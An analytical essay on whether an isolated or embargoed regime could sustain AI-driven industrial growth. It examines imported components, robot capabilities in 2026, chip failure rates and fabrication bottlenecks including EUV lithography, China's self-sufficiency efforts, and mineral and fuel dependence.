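Binder's calculation probably leaves out some imports, because it keeps only the categories that match an American industry. Horowitz and Planting describe a special category for foreign services that no American industry produces, which includes payments for the use of patents and industrial processes. These payments are small compared with the cost of steel or electricity, but they buy the right to use foreign know-how and sometimes help in applying it. A regime could ignore the patents, since foreign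 courts could do little more to it, but it could not force foreigners to help.

Better use of the same data would not solve the problem. BEA estimates each industry's imports, but it has no direct data on which industries use which foreign goods, so it assumes that each industry imports the same share of a product as the country as a whole. If 30% of all bearings come from abroad, the estimates show every industry importing 30% of its bearings, even if machine-tool makers buy all of theirs from one firm in Germany. Finding such dependencies would take surveys of individual firms and their suppliers.

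The assumption is harder to defend for small countries. Binder's growth rate for Slovakia is 0.59, based on only 45 categories covering all products. Slovakia has a large car industry, but much of what it produces depends on designs, tools and parts from abroad. The growth rate shows that Slovakia's broad industry groups use ordinary amounts of capital, but not that the country could make a modern engine controller.

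Binder's estimate of the changeover holds exports minus imports at their present level while the new factories are built, and does not include an embargo. An isolated country would have to go through the same changeover without those imports, when machine tools were scarcest.

Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and that many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base, but he doesn't address where they would get manufactured parts. He also says that governments would struggle to stop an industrial explosion because they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing robots and AI. A regime under embargo couldn't import them, so it would have to develop its own.

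A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. In an isolated country, whether one is even possible depends on whether the country can make or obtain the parts it lacks.

### One missing component

The one-industry economy can be extended to include a part that it cannot make. Suppose every machine contains one imported component, costing 1% of the machine's price, and a machine cannot run without it. After an embargo, no new components arrive, and those in use wear out at the rate $\delta$. The number of working machines can then only fall, so output can be no higher than

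$$Y(t) = Y(0)\,e^{-\delta t}$$

The growth rate $g$ does not appear in this formula. The economy may have the steel, power and robots to double every year, but it has no imported components to put in new machines. If 8% of the components wear out each year, output halves in just under nine years. At 15%, a typical rate for electronic equipment, it halves in under five.

Accounting figures may exaggerate the decline. As Binder notes, much of what statisticians record as wear is obsolescence, and an old machine can keep working after a better one has come out. Careful maintenance would keep it working longer. But some imports are consumables, such as catalysts, special gases and lubricants, and a plant that depends on one of these stops when its stock runs out.

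A stockpile of spare parts lasts for less time if the regime also wants to grow. Suppose it has one spare for every component in use. If it holds output steady, it needs the spares only for repairs, and they last 12.5 years. If it grows at 63% a year, almost all of the spares go into new machines, and they run out after about one year. Output peaks at 1.9 times its original level, then falls by 8% a year, returning to that original level less than nine years after the embargo began.

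Even a very expensive domestic substitute would make a large difference. If the regime can make the component at ten times the import price, capital costs rise by 9% and growth falls only from 0.63 to about 0.58. At a hundred times the price, growth is still 0.28, and output doubles in two and a half years. A regime with capable engineers could therefore keep growing without matching the foreign supplier's price. Akimitsu found that many vital inputs to AI hardware are likewise a small part of the final cost. For such goods, the most important questions are whether the country can make them at all and how soon.

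The economists Jones and Tonetti describe a similar effect in automation, where tasks they call "weak links" hold back total output. In their model, if the set of automated tasks stays fixed, growth slows sharply even though machines keep improving at the tasks they already do. An imported component under an embargo is an extreme weak link, since its supply is zero.

Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people, because workers released from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. Reallocating components in the same way would work only partly. A regime can strip parts from idle machines and luxury-goods factories to keep its arms plants and power stations going for longer. But unlike retrained workers, who can work for decades, salvaged parts such as bearings are already partly worn, and they may not fit.

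### Could AI design around the gap?

An imported component may be irreplaceable today only because engineers have had no reason to replace it. A country with AGI could have a million AI engineers study samples of the part, read every published paper and patent, and test thousands of designs in simulation. They might also design products that don't need the part. For example, a robot maker short of powerful electric motors could use hydraulic joints, though the robot would be heavier and would leak.

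Binder's calculation is too pessimistic here because it assumes that production methods stay fixed. He points out that factories took their present form because people work in them. Machines could hold tools directly instead of gripping handles, and they would not need a workbench at human height. An economy designed for self-sufficiency could also make fewer kinds of goods, such as three models of pump instead of 40 if three were enough. The regime would need only a set of machines that could together make every machine in the set, and this set might be much smaller than the range of industrial products made today.

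How quickly a regime could replace its imports this way is less certain. Much manufacturing skill is tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully write it down. A technician may know from the sound of a grinding machine that the next batch will be bad. A drawing gives the shape of a turbine blade but seldom records what the maker learned about cooling it from hundreds of failed castings. AI systems could rediscover this knowledge, but they would have to run real furnaces and presses, and wait for metal to cool and test parts to wear out.

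China's ballpoint pens are a modest example of replacing an import. For years, China made most of the world's pens but imported the special steel for their tips. In early 2017, a state-owned steelmaker announced that it could produce the steel, after about five years of work. There was little urgency because the imported steel was cheap, and a government under embargo would surely have moved faster. But the steelmaker had to replace only one material for a very cheap product, in a country that already made half the world's steel.

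Tools add a further delay, because a precise part needs a precise machine to make it, and that machine has precise parts of its own. According to Binder, most factories take one or two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and some specialised equipment takes over a year to arrive even when a supplier is willing to sell it. AI engineers could work on a thousand missing parts at once. But if one part needs a new machine, and that machine needs another new machine, they have to be built one after the other. The longest such chain would determine the total time, and more engineers would shorten only the design work.

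Suppose the longest chain takes five years. If the regime had no spares and its components wore out at 8% a year, output would fall by about a third before the home-made part was ready, and could then grow at nearly full speed. That is a severe slump, but many rulers have survived worse. The regime would have survived and might later prosper, but a rival that still traded and doubled its output every two years would have grown more than fivefold in those five years.

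If the regime knew an embargo was coming, it could shorten the wait by buying samples, spare parts and machine tools, and by hiring foreign technicians to train its people and record how they work. A group that seized power suddenly would have only what was already in the country's warehouses.

### What robots could do in late 2026

All of this depends on robots that can do most of what factory workers do. As of late 2026, robots cannot do this, but they are improving fast.

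Google DeepMind released its latest robot model on 10 November. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of AI that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots from the firm Apptronik picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96% of the time, according to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

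The trial was a proof of concept. 凤凰网 reported that Google DeepMind did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts it included or whether the robots kept up with the production line. At a 96% success rate per step, a 20-step job would succeed only 44% of the time if nobody corrected the failures. Robots that notice and repair their own mistakes would do much better.

Google DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, with uneven results. According to *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), from the technology site 智东西, success at closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%, at taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table from 29% to 75%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%. Most of these success rates are too low for a factory, but they have risen quickly.

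General-purpose language models can control robots too, but Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that their success depended heavily on how they were connected to the machine. They mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but they could navigate and handle real objects when they supervised a separate controller already trained for movement. Newer models were much better at changing their approach, though none could yet run a humanoid without such a controller.

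Progress in robotics has surprised people in the field. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* is an interview with a roboticist who devised tasks, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, that he thought would need a sense of touch. Robots managed them within months using only cameras. Each robot learned from hundreds of demonstrations in which a person steered it through the task.

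That method suits work that someone in the country already knows how to do. A regime could use it to spread its best welders' skill to every shipyard, but would have nobody at home to demonstrate a process that only foreign technicians have mastered. Robots would have to learn such a process by trial and error on real equipment, or from AI systems that had worked it out themselves.

Robots are also cheap enough to make Binder's figures plausible. Binder notes that the Chinese firm Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. But the cheapest models are made in Chinese factories near Chinese suppliers. Most other countries would have to import their first robots, or build a supply chain for motors, gears, sensors and batteries before they could make their own.

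The country would need to replace computer chips as well as robot bodies. In Binder's model, the AI that controls each robot runs in a data centre, where chips make up about half of the capital. Data centres account for only 0.5% of output in his fast-growing economy, but the robots would stop if those chips failed and the country could not make more.

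## How long would a regime's chips last, and could it make new ones?

A regime that relied on AI models run from abroad could lose them within hours of a cutoff. Chips inside the country would keep working for years, and better software could make up for many that failed. Replacing them would be much harder, because as of late 2026 no country can make the most advanced AI chips alone. China, which has tried hardest, still depends on foreign machines for the most difficult step.

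### Models that other governments can switch off

Most countries use the best AI models over the internet, from data centres owned by foreign firms. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run leading AI systems.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic understood that officials had learned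 of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but the order gave no details, and the government did not publish it.

Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access. On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos, and on 1 July Fable became available abroad again with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski cite legal commentators who consider the restrictions the first use of export controls against access to a running model. Earlier controls had covered chips and copies of a model's weights (its trained parameters). If allied countries could lose access this quickly as a side effect, a regime under embargo should expect to lose it at once. A group that seized power in the United States would instead have the models on its own territory and the legal power to deny them to others.

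A regime cut off from foreign AI services could still use open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough chips can run them, and no government can recall a copy already downloaded. In July 2026 the Chinese firm Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights fill 2.8 terabytes, about the combined memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Running the model takes somewhat more memory, but a data centre with thousands of chips could still run many copies.

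British and American government testers compared Kimi K3's hacking ability with that of the leading closed models, whose weights their developers keep private. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models in six or seven. A separate test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's browser. The best closed models gained full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. A regime that had stored Kimi K3 would have had a capable system, but a weaker one than those available to its rivals.

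A stored copy also falls behind as newer models improve. The US government has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, and the Chinese government could stop its firms from publishing the next generation. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep copies of the weights, along with the hardware to run them. They estimate that enough domestic capacity for government and critical services would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Most governments could afford that, so even a small regime could keep using AI to run its offices after a cutoff, for as long as its chips lasted.

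### How long installed chips last

Nobody seems to have run a large AI data centre for years without new parts. The best evidence is failure records from centres that still had suppliers. These records vary widely, partly because they count different things.

*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, assumes that 30% of computing hardware is lost each year. It bases this on Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that does most AI work. Titan's GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average. But some of the original units failed much earlier than expected, and later replacements lasted longer, so 30% is probably too high for a stock of sound modern chips.

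*ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters. If every failure were permanent, this would remove between 22% and 46% of the hardware in a year. But operators repair much of the failed hardware and return it to service. Many of IBM's failures needed a repair by the manufacturer, which local technicians would have to learn to do under an embargo. Some faults that can be fixed today would become permanent losses, though a regime could strip dead servers for parts.

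*LUMION* (2025) reports that when Meta trained a large version of its Llama model on 16,000 GPUs, a failure occurred about once every two hours. At that rate, Meta would have lost about 27% of the GPUs in a year if every failure had destroyed one. The permanent loss must have been much lower, because the count includes anything that interrupted the work, even faults that a restart can fix.

Interruptions still reduce capacity. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on an American research system that includes Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Cui projected that operators of larger systems would need 5% to 20% more GPUs than a job requires, to cover for those out of service. Training suffers most, since one failure can stall a job spread over thousands of chips. If a regime mainly ran finished models, a chip failure might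 stop only the copy using that chip.

### A five-year example

Suppose, as an assumption and not a measurement, that a regime permanently loses 9% of its chips each year. After five years it still has 62% of them. Suppose also that better methods halve the computing needed for a given task every year. Its useful capacity is then

$$\frac{C(t)}{C(0)} = (1-f)^t \times 2^{t/h}$$

where $f$ is the share of chips lost each year and $h$ is the number of years it takes for the computing per task to halve. After five years this comes to $0.62 \times 32$, or about 20. The regime can do 20 times as much of the same work as on the day of the embargo, with fewer chips.

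A rival that uses the same methods and doubles its computing hardware every year would end with $32 \times 32$, or 1,024, times its original capacity. If the two started with equal capacity, the rival would then be about fifty times ahead. Better methods help both sides equally, so the gap comes entirely from the rival's new chips and the regime's lost ones.

| Chips lost each year | Chips left after five years | Growth in the regime's useful capacity | Rival's lead |
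|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 62% | 20-fold | 51-fold |
| 20% | 33% | 10-fold | 98-fold |
| 30% | 17% | 5-fold | 190-fold |
| 45% | 5% | 1.6-fold | 640-fold |

If the computing needed for each task halves every year, the regime can do more tasks each year as long as it loses less than half its chips annually. Survival therefore looks fairly easy, since the work of reading intercepted messages or processing tax returns stays roughly the same each year, and even a poorly maintained data centre would get better at it. Keeping pace with a rival looks much harder, because one with fifty times the capacity could train larger models and run far more copies of them, including for cyberattacks.

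The regime's capacity depends heavily on how quickly the computing needed to train a model to a given standard falls. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that it halves every eight months, which would increase the regime's capacity more than 110-fold. But much of the progress comes from experiments on large numbers of chips, and an isolated regime would have fewer chips and no visiting researchers. If it halved its needs only every two years while its rival still did so every year, its capacity would grow 3.5-fold and the rival would end up with about 290 times as much.

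The rival might also expand more slowly. Woodward and Rogoyski note that shortages of power, capital and data may be starting to limit the growth of the largest systems. If the rival's hardware grew by half each year instead of doubling, and both sides again improved their methods equally, the rival's lead after five years would be about 12-fold. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, though chips probably fail faster as they age.

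### What it takes to make an AI chip

Engineers begin with design software, which turns their description of a circuit into a layout of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. A regime could keep using the copies it had, even without a licence. It would lose updates, and it would need new data files to fit its designs to a different factory's process.

The factory, or fab, builds the circuit on a wafer, a thin disc cut from a cylinder of very pure silicon. Its machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it, etch away part of the surface and deposit new material, and then repeat this for dozens of layers. Printing the pattern is called lithography. The narrowest line it can print in one pass is roughly

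$$d = k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light, $NA$ describes how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and $k$ depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good production. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. The best, called immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises $NA$ to 1.35, so $d$ is about 43 nanometres. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, so even with an $NA$ of 0.33 they can print lines of about 12 nanometres. A fab without EUV has to print its finest layers in several DUV passes, and the extra steps make misalignment and defects more likely (Lee, 2026, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*).

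Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines for commercial use. In each machine, a laser hits molten tin 50,000 times a second, heating it to about 200,000°C so that it gives off EUV light. Mirrors that take months to make focus the light. One machine weighs about 180 tons and costs around $250 million. It has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

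An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it in use) and advanced packaging to connect the memory to the processor. Most of the shares below come from Akimitsu.

| Step | Leading suppliers | Main countries |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three firms, 74% | United States, Germany |
| AI processor design | Nvidia, about 86% | United States |
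| Silicon wafers | Five firms, 90% | Japan, Taiwan, Germany, South Korea |
| Fab equipment of all kinds | Five firms, 70% | United States, Netherlands, Japan |
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands |
| Making the most advanced processors | Mostly TSMC, 92% in Taiwan | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix about 57%, with Samsung and Micron supplying the rest | South Korea, United States |
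| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | Taiwan |

The 92% figure for Taiwan comes from an older study and does not include newer plants in the United States. Samsung and Intel can also make advanced processors.

A fab needs a steady supply of materials too. Japanese firms make most of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced lithography, and these spoil within about a year, so a regime could not stockpile them for long. Fabs also use helium, and some chips contain gallium.

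### China's attempt to build every step at home

China is the best available test of how far one country can get in making its own chips. The United States has restricted China's chip industry since 2019, and the Chinese government has spent heavily on substitutes. But China still trades with most of the world, so its results show what a large, rich country can do under partial restrictions.

Chinese firms have replaced a good deal of simpler foreign equipment with domestic tools. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) reports that the domestic share rose from about 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Chinese toolmakers do well in etching and deposition, but they make few lithography machines, without which a fab cannot print circuits. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output of these machines at five a year, against ASML's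 130.

The first five Chinese immersion DUV machines went to fabs for testing in mid-2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Lee reports that mass production is said to have begun, though five machines would equip only a small part of one large fab. Low and colleagues expect commercial-scale production only in the mid-2030s. Until then China will depend on the many DUV machines it has bought from ASML and on foreign spare parts for them.

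SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, uses those machines to make 7-nanometre-class processors, a generation that Taiwan's TSMC began selling in 2018. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited output as a more immediate obstacle than chip design. SMIC's revenue nevertheless reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, with 90.8% of it from customers in China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Much of that revenue comes from older kinds of chip, which Chinese fabs make well and profitably.

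Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is a particular difficulty for AI processors because they are so large. If defects fall at random, the yield is about

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

where $A$ is the chip's area and $D$ is the number of defects per square centimetre. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 82% of phone chips of one square centimetre work, but only 20% of AI chips of eight. Designers can rescue some by switching off the faulty parts. Press reports early in 2025 put the yield of Huawei's main AI processors at about 40%, double the figure of a year before. Under an embargo the cost of the wasted silicon would matter less than the wasted machine time, since halving the yield halves the output of a fab that cannot expand.

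China's finished AI chips are useful but well behind Nvidia's. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026), an article on a small AI news site, estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C runs language models at 60% to 70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. In the low-precision arithmetic that newer models use, it does about one seventh as much as Nvidia's B300. According to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), Huawei expects its next-generation Ascend 960DT to be ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of its original plan. Analysts expect Chinese firms to supply 90% of the country's AI chips, partly because American rules keep Nvidia's best products out. Even at that share, the country could still have far too few chips.

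Chinese memory production is improving quickly. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue at the memory maker CXMT rose more than sevenfold in a year, to $17.8 billion. A worldwide shortage had raised prices, so output grew by much less than revenue. High-bandwidth memory is also harder to make than CXMT's latest products, which are for phones and similar devices.

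EUV remains the largest gap. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Former ASML engineers built it, partly with components from old ASML machines and restricted parts from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. They had particular trouble matching the mirrors that the German firm Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

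In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented its own EUV light source, which it said contained 90% Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports a power of 15 watts and puts mass production three to five years away. ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts, and a weak source exposes wafers too slowly to be worth running.

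Forecasts from outside China are later than the Chinese ones. Low and colleagues use ASML's history to suggest the late 2030s for EUV machines on a commercial scale. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, puts China's advanced chip technology 10 to 15 years behind, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026) reports that the head of Zeiss estimates the EUV gap at about 15 years. Both companies gain if governments believe the lead is safe and let them keep selling older equipment to China. Chinese developers have the opposite incentive. Experts told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that announcing prototypes helps attract money and puts pressure on Washington to relax its controls.

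The forecasts of a few working chips by 2030 and of commercial production in the late 2030s could both be right, because they refer to different milestones. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers didn't sell chips made with EUV until 2019. If China took as long after its 2025 prototype, it would start selling such chips in 2043.

### What the United States could make alone

The United States has different gaps. American firms lead in chip design and design software, and make much of the world's etching, deposition and inspection equipment. TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, and one of its executives said the early yield was slightly higher than at similar plants in Taiwan. In October 2025 Nvidia showed the first wafer of Blackwell AI processors made at the plant. Intel also began production with its most advanced process in Arizona that year.

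Wafer output would probably not be the main limit. TSMC originally planned its first Arizona fab for 20,000 wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 65 chips of the size Nvidia uses. If half of them worked and each processor used two, the fab could supply nearly four million AI processors a year. For comparison, Woodward and Rogoyski put Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres, at about 550,000 processors.

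The other steps would limit that output. At the end of 2025 TSMC still sent its Arizona-made AI chips to Taiwan for advanced packaging, and the American firm Amkor did not expect to start packaging them in Arizona until 2028. Micron, the only American maker of high-bandwidth memory, produced it mainly in Asia. An isolated American regime could have many working processors but too little memory to use them. It could redesign the processors for ordinary memory, which is easier to make but slower, so they would perform worse on large models.

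American fabs also depend on ASML to keep their EUV machines running. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the machines in Taiwan if China invaded, and it could presumably do the same elsewhere. The regime would have leverage too, because ASML makes important parts of its EUV light sources in San Diego. After a complete break, ASML couldn't build new EUV machines until it had replaced that plant, so both sides might choose to keep some trade going.

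### What studies of national self-sufficiency conclude

Woodward and Rogoyski find that no state except the United States and China is credibly on course to develop leading AI systems independently. They add that even these two rely on foreign suppliers at chokepoints such as advanced lithography and Taiwanese chipmaking.

Other countries mostly exchange one kind of dependence for another. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of national AI projects have a foreign partner, usually an American one. The European Union plans four or five centres with about 100,000 processors each, all imported. The United Arab Emirates has invested about $148 billion since early 2024, but to get American chips it had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China.

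Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, argue that self-reliance is a matter of degree, and that complete self-reliance is neither feasible nor desirable. They build a mathematical model in which a government divides its budget between data, computing, AI models and local norms, and separately chooses how open to be. In the model, computing capacity on a scale from 0 to 1 is

$$C = 1 - e^{-ax}$$

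where $x$ is spending and $a$ measures how well the country turns money into capacity. Enough money therefore buys almost any amount of computing, even with the borders closed. No foreign supplier can refuse to sell, so the formula leaves out the main danger for a regime under embargo. The case against isolation rests on the benefits that Singh and Sengupta assign to openness. If a government sees the risks of foreign ties as large enough, the same equations tell it to close its borders completely.

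These studies cover what governments can achieve with human engineers and ordinary budgets, and Woodward and Rogoyski define success as keeping up with the leaders. A regime with very capable AI might do better, and one that wanted only to survive would need much less.

### Could AI shorten the relearning?

Much of the skill that an isolated regime would have to relearn is tacit. Reuters's sources said that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without the company's former engineers. Even without such engineers, a regime relying on AI systems would know that the machines can be built and roughly which approach works. Jeff Koch, an analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that China has the same advantage.

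How much time AI could save depends on how much of the work consists of waiting for physical processes. ASML needed about 18 years to get from a prototype to commercial chips. Suppose a share $s$ of that time went on building and testing equipment, which AI cannot hurry, and AI makes the remaining work $m$ times faster. The total becomes

$$T = 18\left(s + \frac{1-s}{m}\right)$$

If $s$ is one half and $m$ is 10, the job takes about 10 years. Raising $m$ to 1,000 saves less than one more year. If $s$ is one quarter and $m$ is still 10, the job takes about six years. Nobody has measured $s$ for EUV, so these results are only illustrations.

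A regime could reduce the waiting by developing and testing many light sources and mirrors at once. This would take precision equipment, which would also be scarce, and some delays would remain. An advanced wafer spends about three months in a fab, so engineers who need the result of one change before trying the next can try only about four changes a year. AI could help by finding the cause of a defect from fewer wafers and by testing more ideas in simulation first.

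Robots might take over some of the manual work. In the Chinese project, about 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and reassemble them while a camera over each desk films them. Engineers already train robots on demonstrations like these. However, a robot that can reassemble a mirror mount still cannot do other manual work such as polishing the mirror.

It might be quicker to do without EUV. A regime with immersion DUV machines could make chips like Huawei's, build more of them and use more electricity for each task. By the low-precision figures above, it would need about seven Ascend 910Cs to match one B300, plus the equipment to connect them. That would be expensive but could work for a country with plenty of power and fab capacity. A country with no fabs would first have to make or obtain the DUV machines, and Low and colleagues forecast that even China will not build them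 in quantity until the mid-2030s.

If the regime lost 9% of its existing chips each year and took ten years to produce its first home-made ones, it would have 39% of the old chips left by then. The new chips might also be unreliable at first. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of more than 1,600 newly introduced AI processors that had an average of 5.5 disruptions a day when it started up. Per chip, that is about five times the failure rate Meta had with its 16,000 GPUs.

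## Which fuels, minerals and foods would still have to come from abroad?

A country that could build its own robots and chips would still need raw materials, energy and food. Whether it has to import these depends on what is in its ground, what it can refine, and what it can replace with other materials. A large country is usually shorter of refineries than of ores, and it could build refineries over some years. A small country, or one without its own fuel, may lack the raw materials themselves.

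### How much the world has

In an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks whether the world would run short of materials if its economy were two, five or ten times its present size. For most metals it would not. Miners work the richest ores first, so later they have to dig and grind more rock for each tonne of metal. Binder assumes that the equipment they need rises in inverse proportion to the ore's grade, the share of metal in the rock:

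$$m = \frac{q_0}{q}$$

Here $q_0$ is today's grade, $q$ is the grade miners would have reached in the larger economy, and $m$ is how many times as much equipment each tonne would need. Copper ore now averages about 0.5% copper. In an economy five times the present size, miners would be working ore with about 0.25%, so $m$ would be 2. Below roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms mineral grains of its own, and the energy needed to extract it could jump a hundredfold or more. Manufacturers could switch most wiring to aluminium before grades fell that far. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of the copper cable it replaces but weighs half as much.

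The table gives Binder's estimates of $m$. Those for fuels reflect deeper wells and coal seams instead of poorer ore.

| Material | Economy twice today's size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Platinum-group metals | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Coal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Natural gas | 1.3 | about 2 | 3 to 4 |
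| Oil | about 2 | barely possible, if at all | not possible |

More expensive metals would hardly slow growth, because mining is such a small part of the economy. If plants ran day and night, the higher prices would lower the growth rate from 0.79 a year to about 0.77.

Oil is the exception. Producers have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover about 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that building today's factories, roads and machines took 500 billion barrels. Building as many again would take 700 to 1,000 billion, including what vehicles and chemical plants would use in the meantime. Growing the economy to five times its present size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Elsewhere Binder says that oil would last until the economy had quadrupled, but that figure seems to leave out the oil that vehicles and chemical plants would use during that growth.

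A growing economy would therefore have to electrify. At the costs Binder expects for 2030, it could grow at a rate of 0.50 a year on nuclear power, or 0.45 on solar panels with four hours of battery storage. Output would double in about a year and a half, compared with ten or eleven months on today's fossil fuels. At 2023 costs, doubling on solar power with batteries would take nearly two years. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they leave out new transmission lines and backup power for cloudy weeks.

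Dysprosium and the platinum-group metals are hard to obtain without trade, for different reasons. Dysprosium is one of the rare earths, 17 chemically similar metals that occur together in the same ores. It makes up 2% to 4% of the strong magnets in motors that run hot. Magnets made without rare earths store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy. Most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. To get one tonne, a producer may have to mine and process 50 to 100 tonnes of other, unwanted rare earths. An automated economy could discard the surplus, so the obstacle is cost.

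The world produces only 450 to 500 tonnes of platinum-group metals a year, mostly from three deposits in South Africa, Russia and Zimbabwe. Iridium makes up seven or eight tonnes of that. A common type of electrolyser, which makes hydrogen from water, needs about 400 kg of iridium per gigawatt, so the world's yearly output would equip only about 19 gigawatts. An older type of electrolyser needs no iridium.

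### Why world abundance does not help one country

Binder's figures count all the world's deposits, so they apply only to a country that can buy from any of them. Manganese, which steelmakers need, is as plentiful as iron relative to demand, yet the United States imports all of its supply. The Northern Miner's *US mineral supply vulnerable to China chokehold* lists 15 other minerals that the country gets entirely from imports, including gallium, natural graphite and titanium sponge. The United States imports more than half of its supply of 54 minerals. Few countries have as much land or as varied a geology, so most would do worse without trade.

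Countries need many of these imports because they lack mines or processing plants, not because they lack the raw material. Akimitsu finds that China holds 32% of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93% of the world's graphite, and that it holds about 1% of the cobalt but refines 79%. Brazil has a quarter of the world's rare-earth reserves and mines almost none. The clearest case is xenon, a gas used by chipmakers and found in air everywhere. The United States imports 98% of its xenon (Goodin 2026, *Helium and Rare Gases*) because it has few plants that separate the gas from air.

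Manufacturers can replace a material quickly when a decent alternative exists. Cobalt-free batteries grew from about 10% of the electric-car market in 2020 to more than 55% in 2025. But a replacement can create a new dependence. Manufacturers can make graphite from petroleum coke instead of mining it, but the process takes a lot of cheap electricity, and China's share of battery-grade synthetic graphite is even higher than its share of mined graphite. With rare earths and tungsten, manufacturers have mostly reduced the amount in each product rather than replaced them.

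### China's export controls, 2023 to 2026

China's export controls since 2023 show how a dominant refiner can restrict its customers' supplies. In August 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, which are used in chips, radar and infrared optics. In December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, and for magnets containing them. That October it added five more rare earths and extended the rules to foreign-made goods that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese technology.

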